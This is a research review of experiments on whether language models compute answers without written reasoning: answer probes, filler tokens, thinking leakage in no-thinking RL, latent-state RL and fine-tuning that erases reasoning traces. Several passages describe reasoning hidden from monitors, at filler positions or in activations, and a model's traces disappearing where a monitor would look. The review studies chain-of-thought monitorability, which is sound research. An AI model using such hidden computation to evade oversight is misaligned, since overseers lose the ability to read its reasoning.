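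In 215 of 522 exam responses from R1, the probe's confidence was at least 90% from the first step to the end. On a question about the meaning of "New World Order", the probe gave R1's final choice over 90% confidence before the written reasoning began, yet R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. Such text may not contribute to the answer.

The probes could also save computation. Stopping R1 as soon as the probe reached 95% confidence kept 97% of its accuracy on the exam and saved 68% of the tokens. On GPQA Diamond, stopping at 80% confidence also kept 97% of its accuracy and saved half the tokens.

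The probe could predict larger models' answers earlier in the chain. On the exam, its accuracy for the smallest distilled version of R1, with 1.5 billion parameters, began near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the chain, whereas for the full R1, with 671 billion, it was accurate almost immediately. Boppana and colleagues think this probably reflects how much each model knows. If so, pretraining and size are the more likely causes of the early plateau, though R1 and its distilled versions also differ in how they learned to reason.

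A probe can even run before the first word of reasoning. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* describes a simple one for yes-or-no questions. It averages the activations at the last token of the prompt over questions that the model goes on to answer "yes", does the same for "no", and subtracts:

w = μ(yes) − μ(no)

For a new question with activations x, the score is the cosine of the angle between x and w. If high scores reliably predict "yes", the activations already contain information about the answer at that point.

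However, a probe may detect something other than a decision. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, point out that just before a model writes the name of a candidate answer, its activations must contain the information needed to write it. They tested this on artificial puzzles with several candidates, using Qwen3.5-4B with thinking turned off and a written explanation before the answer. At the token before a wrong candidate's name, one probe identified that candidate 96.6% of the time. A second probe, trained to identify the eventual answer at the same position, was correct 22.1% of the time, compared with 18.6% for guessing. Accuracy in predicting the eventual answer was at chance 16 tokens before the model stated it in its conclusion and reached 85.7% one token before.

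Qwen3-8B with thinking on gave the opposite result. On ordinary MMLU questions, the final answer was much easier to read with a probe than the next candidate. Han and colleagues don't claim to know why, because the model, the task and the type of probe had all changed. Their objection is also weaker against *Reasoning Theater*, where forced answers showed the same early plateau, because a forced answer makes the model choose, whatever it was about to mention.

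### Reasoning models next to ordinary ones

Most truncation studies test only reasoning models, which leaves out the comparison that matters most here. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* includes three kinds of model and reports how often the chain changed a model's initial answer:

| Kind of model | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary instruction-tuned models | 25% |
| Full reasoning models | 24% |
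| Distilled reasoning models | 65% |

Full reasoning models did not change their answers more often than ordinary models, as they should have if reasoning training had made them depend on text for most of their answers. When their answers did change, the change was more often a correction. This is some evidence that reasoning training does not cause large-scale erosion of answers without written reasoning, but the models differ in more than reasoning training.

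The distilled models began with much more uncertainty and relied far more on written reasoning, so results from them may overstate how much reinforcement learning makes a model depend on that reasoning.

*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* follows one model through training, using the truncation score described earlier on 40 puzzle tasks. Changes in that score did not correlate significantly with changes in accuracy (0.17, where 1 is a perfect correlation). How much the model improved at a task was largely unrelated to how much it came to depend on written reasoning for it.

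### Filler in place of working

Replacing written reasoning with filler removes its content but leaves the model extra positions to compute over. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues replaced whole chains of thought with strings of dots, up to the length of the longest chain the model had written for a question, and accuracy didn't rise on any of their eight tasks. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) notes that filler didn't help Claude 2 or GPT-3.5 either, although its own experiments showed that transformers can use filler on certain artificial tasks.

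Some recent models do benefit from filler or repetition. In Greenblatt's test, adding filler or repeating the problem raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 45% to 51%. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested 13 models using a count from 1 to 100 as filler. Opus 4.5 improved from 45.8% to 57.0% on artificial problems with five to seven nested operations, and from 71.8% to 81.8% on four-digit multiplication. Opus 4.6 gained 30 points on the nested problems, but selection effects may have inflated that figure because the model's interface didn't let the researchers insert the filler themselves. Several other models gained nothing.

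In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) examined the internals of open models to find out what happens at the filler positions. Their tasks included adding two factual values, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, and solving a chain of short equations.

| Model | Two facts, without → with filler | Equations, without → with filler |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 21% → 24% | 31% → 61% |
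| Kimi K2 | 27% → 36% | 18% → 36% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 39% → 48% | 31% → 46% |

The researchers translated the activations at each layer and position into the tokens they most resembled, a method called the logit lens. In DeepSeek V3, the first number appeared at the early dots and the second at later ones. The sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When the model got a question wrong, both numbers were usually present but the sum was missing, so in those cases the model had recalled the facts but failed to add them.

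To test whether the model used this information, they took two questions that differed in one fact and copied the activations stored at the dots from one question to the other. For the first of the two numbers, this moved the source question's answer from 88th to 18th place among the model's candidate tokens. Copying only the 12 positions where the number was readable achieved 93% of that shift, while copying the other 41 did very little. This part of the computation therefore took place at dots that would tell an overseer reading the text nothing, though the overseer could still have read the activations. On these simple tasks, an automated procedure recovered the hidden values 82% to 94% of the time with help from another language model.

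Filler doesn't replace written reasoning, because it lets the model do more computation in parallel but doesn't add sequential steps. A dot is the same token whatever the model has computed, so it gives the next pass no result to build on. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* concludes that filler can't take a transformer beyond TC⁰, the class of problems it can already solve without written steps. Brauer and colleagues' readings are consistent with this, since with filler the intermediate values of the equations appeared across the layers in the same order as in an ordinary immediate answer, but were spread over more positions.

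Some of the gain from filler may not come from computation about the question. Baherwani and colleagues blocked the filler positions in Qwen3-235B from using any earlier text, and filler still helped on multiplication problems given without solved examples. In that case, the filler may have helped only by changing how the model distributed its attention.

Filler can also help a model follow an instruction without written reasoning. The same researchers told Opus 4.5 to multiply two numbers but to reply "N/A" if the product was odd. It obeyed on 33.5% of the odd products without filler and 44.5% with it, and its multiplication was no less accurate. Filler brought no significant gain on two harder conditions. The model can also apply the odd-number rule without multiplying, since a product is odd exactly when both numbers end in an odd digit.

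### Whether reasoning training causes the filler gain

The spread of reasoning training between 2023 and 2025 may not explain why filler had no effect in the earlier tests but helped in the later ones. Models also grew and their pretraining changed over those years, and the later tests used different problems from Lanham and colleagues' multiple-choice questions.

The open models are stronger evidence against that explanation. According to Brauer and colleagues, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 had no reinforcement learning for chains of thought, yet V3's 30-point gain on the equations is the largest in their results. Reasoning training is therefore not necessary for the effect. It also doesn't guarantee the effect, since the hybrid model Qwen3.5-397B fell from 18.9% to 16.0% with filler on the nested arithmetic problems.

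Direct training on filler has brought little benefit so far. Baherwani and colleagues used reinforcement learning on Qwen3-235B with filler before each answer and rewarded only the answers. The model developed strong preferences for certain kinds of filler, such as lists of colours, and got better at the tasks, but having filler gave it no lasting advantage over having none.

Kimi K2 and its reasoning-trained successor K2.5 come closest to a before-and-after comparison. Without filler, K2.5 scored 12 to 13 points higher than K2 on both tasks. Its gain from filler was about the same as K2's on the two facts and slightly smaller on the equations. This would be expected if reasoning training improved immediate answers without changing the model's ability to use filler. But K2.5 is a later release whose other training may also differ, so these results can't be attributed to reasoning training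 alone. Comparing DeepSeek-V3-Base with R1-Zero could isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because that is the only training that separates them. The test would only require giving both models the same questions with and without dots.

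## Experiments that train models without written reasoning

Researchers can remove written reasoning during training as well as at test time. If a model practises answering without reasoning first, the update includes the term for such answers, which ordinary reasoning training omits. Any improvement should then indicate how much reinforcement learning can improve these answers directly. However, a model rewarded only for correct answers may start reasoning again wherever it is free to write.

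### Reinforcement learning in no-thinking mode

Zhu and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen3 models of three sizes, always with an empty thinking block. At each training step, a model answered 256 mathematics problems five times each, and the reward depended only on the final answer. The researchers then tested the models twice on each of the 90 AIME problems from 2022 to 2024, allowing up to 32,768 tokens per reply.

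After 67 steps, the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy had risen from 17% to 43%. Its replies had also changed a great deal, so the rise doesn't by itself show that the model had learned to answer without written reasoning.

| | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per reply, before → after | 2,500 → 4,700 | 3,000 → 6,300 | 2,700 → 7,200 |
| Reflection words per reply, before → after | 1.2 → 3.3 | 2.1 → 9.5 | 1.3 → 13.0 |
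| Think win rate after training | 84% | 86% | 94% |
| Activation shift after training | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Original model's accuracy in thinking mode | 43% | 69% | 74% |

In thinking mode, the original models write 16,000 to 18,000 tokens per response, including about 120 to 130 reflection words (expressions such as "wait", "hmm" and "let me check").

The think win rate uses the original model, π₀, as a judge. It reads a finished reply y once after the thinking prompt and once after the no-thinking prompt, and the score is the average difference per token:

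score(y) = (1 ÷ length of y) × Σₜ [ log π₀(yₜ | thinking prompt, y₁…yₜ₋₁) − log π₀(yₜ | no-thinking prompt, y₁…yₜ₋₁) ]

A higher score means the text is more typical of thinking mode. The win rate is the chance that a reply from the trained model outscores one of the original model's no-thinking replies. It would be 50% if training had changed nothing, and it is 100% for text from real thinking blocks.

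The activation shift compares activations in the middle layer while the models read the same fixed text. Let v be the difference between the original model's average activations in its two modes, and δ the difference that training made in no-thinking mode. The shift is

α = (δ · v) ÷ (v · v)

so 0 means no movement toward thinking mode, and 1 means movement by the full distance between the modes. The larger model moved 0.56 of the way. It also moved about as far, 0.58 of the length of v, in directions at right angles to v, so thinking mode doesn't account for everything that changed.

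Zhu and colleagues call this return of thinking-mode behaviour "thinking leakage". But a model that had learned better methods might also write longer replies with more uses of "wait". To test whether the leakage caused the gain in accuracy, they directly changed the models' weights, activations and attention.

### Amplifying the weight update

Zhu and colleagues built models with weights W₀ + c · ΔW for several values of c, where W₀ is the original weights and ΔW is the change from training. This required no further training. If training had been moving the model toward its own thinking mode, a larger c should move it further that way.

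| Multiplier c | Accuracy | Tokens per reply | Replies that finished | Replies with a closing tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.8% | 7,700 | 100% | 0% |
| 1.5 | 57.2% | 10,500 | 97% | 6.1% |
| 2 | 69.4% | 14,200 | 90% | 19.4% |
| 3 | 72.2% | 19,200 | 82% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 61.1% | 24,700 | 59% | 53.9% |
| 5 | 41.7% | 28,400 | 34% | 40.6% |

The last column shows the oddest result in the study. In no-thinking mode, the prompt has already opened and closed the thinking block. The original model never wrote the closing tag in 1,260 replies, but half of the replies at c = 3 contained one. Across all the amplified models, the tag came at a median of 91% of the way through the reply, compared with 92% in real thinking mode. The reward did not depend on this tag, so its most likely source is the original model's thinking mode.

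An earlier checkpoint gives stronger evidence that training had found existing abilities. After 15 steps, the model scored only 19.4%, barely better than at the start, but multiplying that small update by 7 raised accuracy to 68.3%. Fifteen steps probably couldn't have taught the model so much mathematics, but they could well have been enough to find the direction of a mode it already had.

Zhu and colleagues also got a large improvement without reinforcement learning. They took the original model's average difference between thinking and no-thinking activations and added it to the model's middle layer while it wrote. Accuracy rose from 19% to 60%, and the replies grew to 15,800 tokens. At half that strength, the model used about as many reflection words as the trained one but scored only 29%. Training therefore did more than make the model pause and reconsider, although adding one fixed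 direction is a crude way to imitate thinking mode.

No amplified model beat the 74% that the original model scored in thinking mode. This fits the view that training only gave access to abilities the model already had, but 74% is a rough ceiling. At c = 3, 18% of the replies ran out of tokens, which limits the score regardless of ability. The researchers also chose the multipliers by testing them on the same 90 problems, so 72.2% is the best of several attempts.

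### Exchanging eight directions between models

The second intervention separates thinking-mode activations from everything else that training changed. For each layer, Zhu and colleagues found eight directions that best captured how the original model's activations differed between the two modes. They chose these directions using only the original model and 128 training problems, so the trained model did not influence the choice.

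One model then wrote a reply while the other read the same tokens. The researchers replaced the writer's activations along those eight directions with the reader's, at every position and in every layer except the last. As controls, they did the same with the eight directions along which the no-thinking activations varied most, and with eight random directions.

| Model writing the reply | Directions taken from the other model | Accuracy | Tokens per reply | Share of the gain |
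|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 18.9% | 2,700 | – |
| Trained | None | 41.1% | 7,000 | – |
| Trained | Thinking | 24.4% | 4,200 | 75% removed |
| Trained | Most variable | 36.1% | 6,200 | 22% removed |
| Trained | Random | 41.7% | 6,900 | None removed |
| Original | Thinking | 30.0% | 4,500 | 50% transferred |
| Original | Most variable | 24.4% | 3,100 | 25% transferred |
| Original | Random | 21.1% | 2,800 | 10% transferred |

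Each row covers 180 replies, and training had added 40 correct ones. Restoring the original thinking directions removed 30 of the 40, while restoring the most variable directions removed 9. The researchers had chosen this comparison in advance, and chance would rarely produce a gap of 21 replies. The transfer in the other direction is less certain. The original model gave 20 more correct replies with the thinking directions and 10 more with the control, a difference that could easily be noise.

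Accuracy rose and fell with reply length in these tests. Removing the thinking directions shortened the trained model's replies from 7,000 tokens to 4,200 and reduced reflection words from 13.0 to 3.9. The gain therefore depends on the long replies. This doesn't quite prove that the model learned nothing new, since any better methods it learned might also need long replies.

### The attention heads that read the empty block

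The prompts for the two modes differ only in the four tokens of the empty thinking block. Those tokens can affect later ones only through attention heads, the parts of each layer that fetch information from earlier positions. About 90% of Qwen3-8B's 1,152 heads give the block less than 1% of their attention, and seven give it 10% or more.

Zhu and colleagues blocked the original model's attention heads from reading the empty block and measured how far activations shifted on fixed text. Blocking every head gave an α of 1.11, slightly past thinking mode. Blocking only the 5% of heads that attended most to the block gave 0.78, while blocking random sets of the same size gave 0.03 on average. No-thinking mode therefore depends on a few dozen heads that detect an empty block.

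Reinforcement learning worked largely through the same heads. When the researchers replaced the output of one layer-18 head in the original model with that head's output from the trained model, this swap alone produced 44% of the activation shift at 8 billion parameters and 37% at 4 billion. That head is among the top 0.2% for attention to the block in both models. In the smallest model, a different head produced 54%. These percentages aren't additive across heads, and they measure changes in activations rather than accuracy, which the researchers didn't test for individual heads.

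The location of the weight changes supports the same account. When Zhu and colleagues deleted the part of the update that writes directly into the thinking directions, accuracy stayed at 43%. Over 99% of the shift came from the original weights acting on slightly different inputs. They point out that any small update to a large network would probably produce this pattern, so it can't be used to tell old computation from new.

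### Why the reward favours thinking

The reward has no term for length or style. To find where the pressure on them came from, Zhu and colleagues had the original 8-billion-parameter model generate 20 replies to each of 256 training questions, then divided the replies into groups of five, as in training. They scored each correct reply +1 and each wrong one −1.

The advantages below use the usual GRPO formula, except that this version divides the sum of squared differences by 4 instead of 5 to compute the standard deviation. The win rates compare each kind of reply with all the sampled replies.

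| Correct replies in the group | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong | Think win rate if correct | Think win rate if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.79 | −0.45 | 57.8% | 51.9% |
| 2 | +1.10 | −0.73 | 54.3% | 52.2% |
| 3 | +0.73 | −1.10 | 46.8% | 45.2% |
| 4 | +0.45 | −1.79 | 40.5% | 38.0% |

Correct answers to hard questions get the largest advantages, and these replies are the most like thinking. Wrong answers to hard questions get the smallest penalties. Neither pattern shows that thinking helped, because harder questions may lead the model to think more. Comparing replies within a row is better, because the groups in a row are equally difficult. In every row, the correct replies were more like thinking than the wrong ones, by 1.6 to 5.9 points.

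That preference is small, but training applies it thousands of times. The researchers also computed a single update from these replies, which moved the activations toward thinking mode by 0.0075 on the α scale. The movement was −0.0022 when they shuffled the advantages within each group and 0.0006 when they rewarded every reply equally. The model therefore moves toward thinking because thinking-like replies are right slightly more often, not because it is trained on its own output.

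These results all come from one model family, Qwen3, and most of the interventions used a single model from it. Qwen3's developers deliberately trained it to have two modes, so its answers without written reasoning could improve by drawing on a much stronger thinking mode. A base model with no thinking mode would have to improve in some other way. The training also capped the larger model's replies at 8,000 tokens. Up to 14% of replies reached that limit late in the run, and a higher cap might have produced even more leakage.

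The most important limit on what this shows about immediate answers is that nobody measured them. The rise from 17% to 43% is in N, and D could have risen or fallen. Someone who saw only the accuracy would think the model needed less written reasoning, but it had learned to write more.

### Rewarding short answers

Leakage requires space for extra text, and some experiments allow very little. In *Learning to Reason Across Parallel Samples for LLM Reasoning*, Qi, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained small models to read a mathematics problem and several solutions by a larger model, then give one final answer. They used GRPO with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0.05 for a wrong one in the right format. They trained one version that could think before answering and another that had to answer directly.

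These are the results with five solutions to read, after training on GSM8K problems:

| Size | Average of five test sets, thinking | Average, no thinking | MATH, thinking | MATH, no thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 49.8% | 49.0% | 58.6% | 62.4% |
| 1.5 billion | 51.3% | 50.0% | 71.6% | 63.2% |
| 3 billion | 55.2% | 53.9% | 75.0% | 72.6% |

Removing the thinking lowered scores by about one point on average. The averages are not very reliable, because two of the five sets have only 30 and 40 problems, and on MATH the middle-sized model lost more than 8 points.

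The thinking versions wrote little reasoning, however. Their responses got much shorter early in training and often only repeated the placeholder text from the instructions, so the experiment compares almost no reasoning with none. Qi and colleagues suggest that the solutions in the prompt made further reasoning less useful. That seems right, because one thinking version, with 3 billion parameters, scored 79.2% on MATH, and 75.6 percentage points of that came from answers copied from one of the solutions.

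Cutting the last 10% from every solution, which often removes the answer, lowered the average score of the model trained only by reinforcement learning from 56.1% to 34.5%. A version that had first learned to write out its reasoning scored 47.1% on the same cut solutions, so writing helped a lot when some of the work was left to do. This suggests that these models could do without their own written reasoning mainly because the solutions already contained another model's reasoning.

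Short answers in vision tasks are different because the information is in the image and often only needs recognising. *Taxonomy-Aware Representation Alignment for Hierarchical Visual Recognition with Large Multimodal Models* (2026) trains a model to classify images using a prompt that requires a direct answer. The reward depends only on accuracy, with no bonus for a reasoning format. The paper uses this method because earlier work had found that reinforcement learning without thinking could beat reinforcement learning with thinking on classification, especially in smaller models.

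*On the Suitability of Reinforcement Fine-Tuning to Visual Tasks* (2025) disagrees in part. It concludes that thinking is essential for models that handle images, but that encouraging longer thinking doesn't always help, possibly because such tasks involve more recognition than reasoning. The two conclusions may be compatible if a sentence or two of description helps and several paragraphs don't, but neither amounts to a general rule for visual tasks.

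How researchers remove the reasoning also matters here. *PixelThink* (2025), a paper on marking out objects in images, distinguishes two no-thinking baselines. One takes a model already trained with reasoning and tells it to write none, which tests how well the old skill carries over to a new format. The other trains the model again without the reasoning reward, which tests what it can learn when it never reasons in text.

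The tasks that lose little without written reasoning don't require a long series of intermediate results. To classify an image or pick out a good solution, the model mostly has to recognise something in its input. Recall is similar, except that the information is in the weights, and the recall experiments by Yang and colleagues showed large gains from rewarding immediate answers.

Thinking can help during training even when it consists of only a short plan. In the grid task described earlier, where an agent must visit two corners in order, Hanna and Corrado compared agents that could output thoughts with agents that couldn't. With the same pre-training, the agent that could output thoughts learned significantly faster, though pre-training also helped the one that couldn't. Without pre-training, neither kind learned the task, because the agents almost never reached the reward by chance.

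### Reinforcement learning on hidden states

A model can also do its intermediate steps without text by feeding its final activations back in as the next input. This is a form of recurrent depth, in which activations pass through the same layers more than once before the model produces a token. The model therefore does more serial computation than an ordinary model does for an immediate answer, and an overseer can't read any of it.

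GRPO is hard to apply to models that reason in their activations instead of in text, because it only works if attempts at the same question differ. Written attempts differ because the model samples each token at random, but activations involve no sampling, so every attempt comes out the same. *Dropout-GRPO* (2026) makes the attempts differ by switching off a random set of units for each one and keeping those units off throughout it. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 27.29% to 29.01%, a gain small enough that some or all of it could be due to chance.

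*Latent-GRPO* (2026) also found the direct approach unstable, partly because several hidden paths can lead to a correct answer, and training the model toward all of them at once can produce a harmful blend. It reports stable gains after changing how the method samples and selects attempts, with much shorter reasoning chains than GRPO on written text. Reinforcement learning can therefore improve reasoning that nobody can read, if a developer builds the model for it. This doesn't show whether ordinary reasoning training does so as a side effect.

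### When fine-tuning removes the reasoning

The reverse experiment starts with a model that writes its reasoning and trains it on examples that have none. In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) fine-tuned four open reasoning models on 2,674 chemistry questions. Each target response contained an explanation and then the answer, with an empty thinking block or none, depending on the model's usual format.

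The table shows accuracy and the number of "valid" traces before and after fine-tuning, on new chemistry questions and on GSM8K. A trace is valid if its thinking block is complete, not empty and separate from the answer.

| Model | Chemistry accuracy | Chemistry valid traces | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K valid traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 28.9% → 54.1% | 73.0% → 0.0% | 95.3% → 79.5% | 98.4% → 60.2% |
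| Llama-R1-8B | 32.4% → 54.5% | 57.4% → 0.2% | 85.9% → 69.9% | 93.8% → 58.6% |
| Nemotron-7B | 34.0% → 53.5% | 73.0% → 0.0% | 94.5% → 92.4% | 100.0% → 99.4% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 23.8% → 19.9% | 83.6% → 59.2% | 96.5% → 41.4% | 99.6% → 44.9% |

In three of the models, written reasoning on chemistry disappeared while accuracy rose by about 20 points or more. For Qwen3-8B, only about 10% of chemistry traces were valid after 400 of the 2,000 training steps, and none were by step 700. Someone who tracked only accuracy would have considered the run a success and missed that the model no longer wrote its reasoning where a monitor would look for it.

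Qwen3-8B's losses on GSM8K after fine-tuning seem to have come mostly from replies that broke off before the thinking ended, which made up 18.2% of the total. Another 60.2% of replies had valid traces, and 98.4% of those were right, which accounts for 59.2 points of the fine-tuned model's 79.5% accuracy. The other 21.7% had an empty thinking block. If the unfinished replies all counted as wrong, as they seem to have done for Olmo-3-7B, about 93% of the replies with an empty block must have been right. Skipping the thinking therefore lowered accuracy very little on these simple problems, at least on the ones where the model skipped it.

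These replies are still not immediate answers, because the training had taught the model to explain before answering.

Qwen3-8B could still reason in the block after fine-tuning had weakened its habit of doing so. Twist and colleagues used another model to grade 100 of its reasoning traces from before fine-tuning and 100 from after, and 94% and 92% were graded correct. A small change to the training could preserve the habit too. Training on text with an empty block teaches the model to leave the block empty, so the researchers did not train it to predict those tokens. Qwen3-8B then still wrote valid traces on 81.4% of chemistry questions and 99.8% of GSM8K problems, though its chemistry accuracy reached only 42.8%.

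Together with the leakage experiments, this suggests that whether a model writes out its reasoning is much easier to change than its underlying ability to reason. A few dozen GRPO steps brought thinking back in a model told not to think, and a few hundred steps of fine-tuning removed it from models that normally think. The exception was Olmo-3-7B, which often stopped partway through its thinking, long before it reached the token limit. Its post-training had relied on reinforcement learning, whereas the other three models had learned to reason mainly by imitation. Twist and colleagues suggest that the earlier reinforcement learning may have interacted badly with the fine-tuning, but they didn't test this.

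### The same lessons with and without reasoning

The same study includes a fairly close comparison of students trained on ordinary instruction data with students trained on reasoning data. Twist and colleagues made a second version of the training set by asking GPT-5 mini to write a short reasoning trace for each question, and got usable traces for 90% of the questions. The questions and target answers stayed the same, so the main difference was whether the student also saw reasoning.

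| Student | Chemistry, no traces | Chemistry, with traces | GSM8K, no traces | GSM8K, with traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 54.1% | 50.8% | 79.5% | 96.7% |
| Llama-R1-8B | 54.5% | 55.3% | 69.9% | 68.4% |
| Nemotron-7B | 53.5% | 44.7% | 92.4% | 92.8% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 19.9% | 10.9% | 41.4% | 21.1% |

On chemistry, the students trained without traces did about as well as the others or better. Most of these scores have a margin of error of around 7 points, so only the gaps for Nemotron-7B and Olmo-3-7B are large enough to mean much, and in both cases the student trained without traces scored higher. The 17-point advantage of traces for Qwen3-8B on GSM8K comes mostly from the format of the training text. When the researchers omitted the thinking block from that text instead of leaving it empty, Qwen3-8B scored 96.3% without traces.

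So for chemistry questions like these, a model can learn as well from explanations and answers as from another model's reasoning. The comparison can't show what the student models would have learned from scratch, because all four could already reason in writing. All the training was also by imitation, and another model's brief summaries are a poor substitute for the long chains of reasoning that a model finds through its own trial and error.

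*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) adds a comparison that includes reinforcement learning. It trained 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 to judge research ideas and tested them on a separate set built by other researchers. The version fine-tuned to answer directly scored 63.4%. Four others were trained with variants of GRPO to reason first, most of them after some fine-tuning, and scored 56.5%, 61.8%, 65.9% and 67.5%.

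The best reasoning version scored 4 points higher than the direct version, but two other reasoning versions scored lower than the direct one. The untrained model scored 2.7% without thinking and 20.1% with thinking. These scores are so low for a comparison between ideas that many of its replies probably contained no usable answer. On this kind of judgement, any training mattered far more than whether the model wrote out its reasons.

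## What reasoning training changes inside the model

A base model has only been through pretraining and has no thinking mode. Reasoning training might build new computation into the network, or it might make the model use computation it learned in pretraining more often. New computation inside the forward pass could improve answers without written reasoning, or overwrite something they rely on. Using existing computation more often might not change these answers if it mostly affects what the model writes.

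### Sampling a base model many times

One way to test whether training adds new abilities is to give the base model many attempts at each problem. If it already solves a problem once in 200 tries, training that makes it succeed every second try hasn't taught it something entirely new. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made this comparison on mathematics, programming and problems with images in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. For mathematics they used Llama-3.1-8B and several Qwen2.5 models, all trained with reinforcement learning directly after pretraining.

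The trained models were well ahead at pass@1. As the number of attempts grew, the base models caught up and usually overtook them. On the Minerva set, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. The researchers also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves and tested it on 821 hard competition problems from a set called Omni-MATH:

| GRPO steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
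| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the gain at pass@1 came in the first 150 steps, while pass@256 hardly changed. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by another 3 points but lowered pass@256 by more than 4. But with two other training algorithms, RLOO and Reinforce++, pass@256 finished level with the base model, at 69.2% and 69.7%.

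On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. A version trained with reinforcement learning solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. Yue and colleagues also measured the probabilities the base model assigned to the trained model's responses to two AIME problems. These were fairly high, similar to those of the base model's own more typical responses. They conclude that reinforcement learning makes a model better at finding reasoning it could already produce, but narrows the range of problems it can solve.

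*Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (Kim, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for the narrowing. GRPO gets no training signal from a question if every attempt in the group is wrong. Suppose a model gets a question right 4 times in 256. With 8 attempts per group, all of them will fail about 88% of the time, so the question rarely contributes to an update. Easier questions contribute almost every time, so training mostly adjusts the weights to fit them. In the paper's experiment with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Math, training questions that the base model had got right 65 to 128 times out of 256 gained 36.6 points on average, while those it had got right 1 to 4 times gained 0.6 points. About a sixth of the test questions that the base model had got right 1 to 4 times were never answered correctly after training.

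### Correct answers from incorrect reasoning

A base model that makes 1,024 attempts at a problem will sometimes be right by accident. On an AIME problem, 1,024 random guesses would include the correct answer about 64% of the time, so a high pass@k with that many attempts may be weak evidence of reasoning.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, made this objection and proposed a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K. It uses the usual pass@k formula but counts a response as correct only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. If a model gets 5 of 1,024 answers right and all 5 rest on faulty reasoning, the problem counts as solved under pass@1024 but unsolved under the new measure. In one real case, Qwen2.5-32B had to find a bound for every rhombus of a certain kind drawn on a hyperbola.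 It assumed that the rhombus was a square and misplaced the intersection of the diagonals, but still arrived at the correct answer, 480.

There were too many responses to check by hand, so the researchers used another reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, to check each one three times. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, the same model after reinforcement learning on 17,000 mathematics problems. On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up with the trained model, as Yue and colleagues had also found. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every K up to 1,024. The gap was larger on the 2025 problems, which were released after the base model's training data ended.

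This result doesn't extend to every test. On MATH-500 and AMC 2023, the base model could also reach correct reasoning with enough attempts, and on Minerva the trained model showed no improvement. Further reinforcement learning on mathematics brought no clear gain at large K to models that were already distilled for reasoning, even when the reasoning was checked. It did bring a gain in programming, where AceReason-Nemotron-7B beat the distilled model it came from at large K on most versions of LiveCodeBench. On that benchmark, a program has to pass its tests, and lucky guesses are very rare.

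Yue and colleagues also checked for guessing by reading the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest AIME problems that each model solved. Of the six such problems they could judge for the base model, five had at least one valid solution, compared with four of six for the trained model. This is a good reason not to dismiss the base model's successes as luck, but the sample is very small. Wen and colleagues checked far more responses with an 8-billion-parameter model as the judge, which may be better at following the style of a trained reasoning model. Their evidence that training can extend the range of problems a model solves is strongest for programming, where it doesn't depend on a judge.

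There is also a theoretical part to the reply. Let p be the share of responses with correct reasoning, α the chance that correct reasoning leads to the right answer, and β the chance that faulty reasoning does. For large groups, the average advantage of a response with correct reasoning is

(1 − p)(α − β) ÷ σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. It is positive whenever α is larger than β. With p = 0.2, α = 0.9 and β = 0.1, responses with correct reasoning have an average advantage of about +1.46 and the others about −0.36. Rewarding only the final answer therefore favours sound reasoning on average, even though some faulty responses also get the reward.

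A correct answer after faulty reasoning might be luck, or the model might have worked it out in its activations while the text went wrong. CoT-Pass@K excludes both kinds of answer and pass@k counts both, so neither measure shows how often the model worked out the answer in its activations. The dispute is therefore about what models can do when they write out their reasoning, and it could be resolved without settling anything about D.

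### Better text from a similar model

If reinforcement learning only made the base model's good responses more common, fine-tuning the base model on a selection of those responses should work about as well. To test this, Kim and colleagues fine-tuned the base model on up to eight of its own correct responses to each training question, then did the same with responses from the version trained by reinforcement learning.

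| Model | Accuracy on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| Base model | 62.6% |
| Base model, after imitating its own correct responses | 63.4% |
| Model trained by reinforcement learning | 74.8% |
| Base model, after imitating the trained model's correct responses | 74.2% |

Training the base model on the reinforcement-trained model's responses produced nearly all the improvement that reinforcement learning had, while training it on its own responses produced very little. The reinforcement-trained model's responses weren't noticeably longer than the base model's and contained no more words like "wait", so their advantage must come from something harder to count. Wen and colleagues found much the same at 32 billion parameters, where training a model to imitate DAPO-Qwen-32B's reasoning nearly reproduced DAPO-Qwen-32B's single-try accuracy.

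Kim and colleagues infer that reinforcement learning produced responses outside the base model's range. This could be compatible with Yue and colleagues' seemingly opposite finding that the base model assigns high probability to the trained model's responses. If a solution has 20 steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, it completes the whole solution about 12% of the time. At 98% per step, it does so about 67% of the time. Each step would be likely under the base model, but the base model would rarely produce a whole solution with as few errors as the trained model's.

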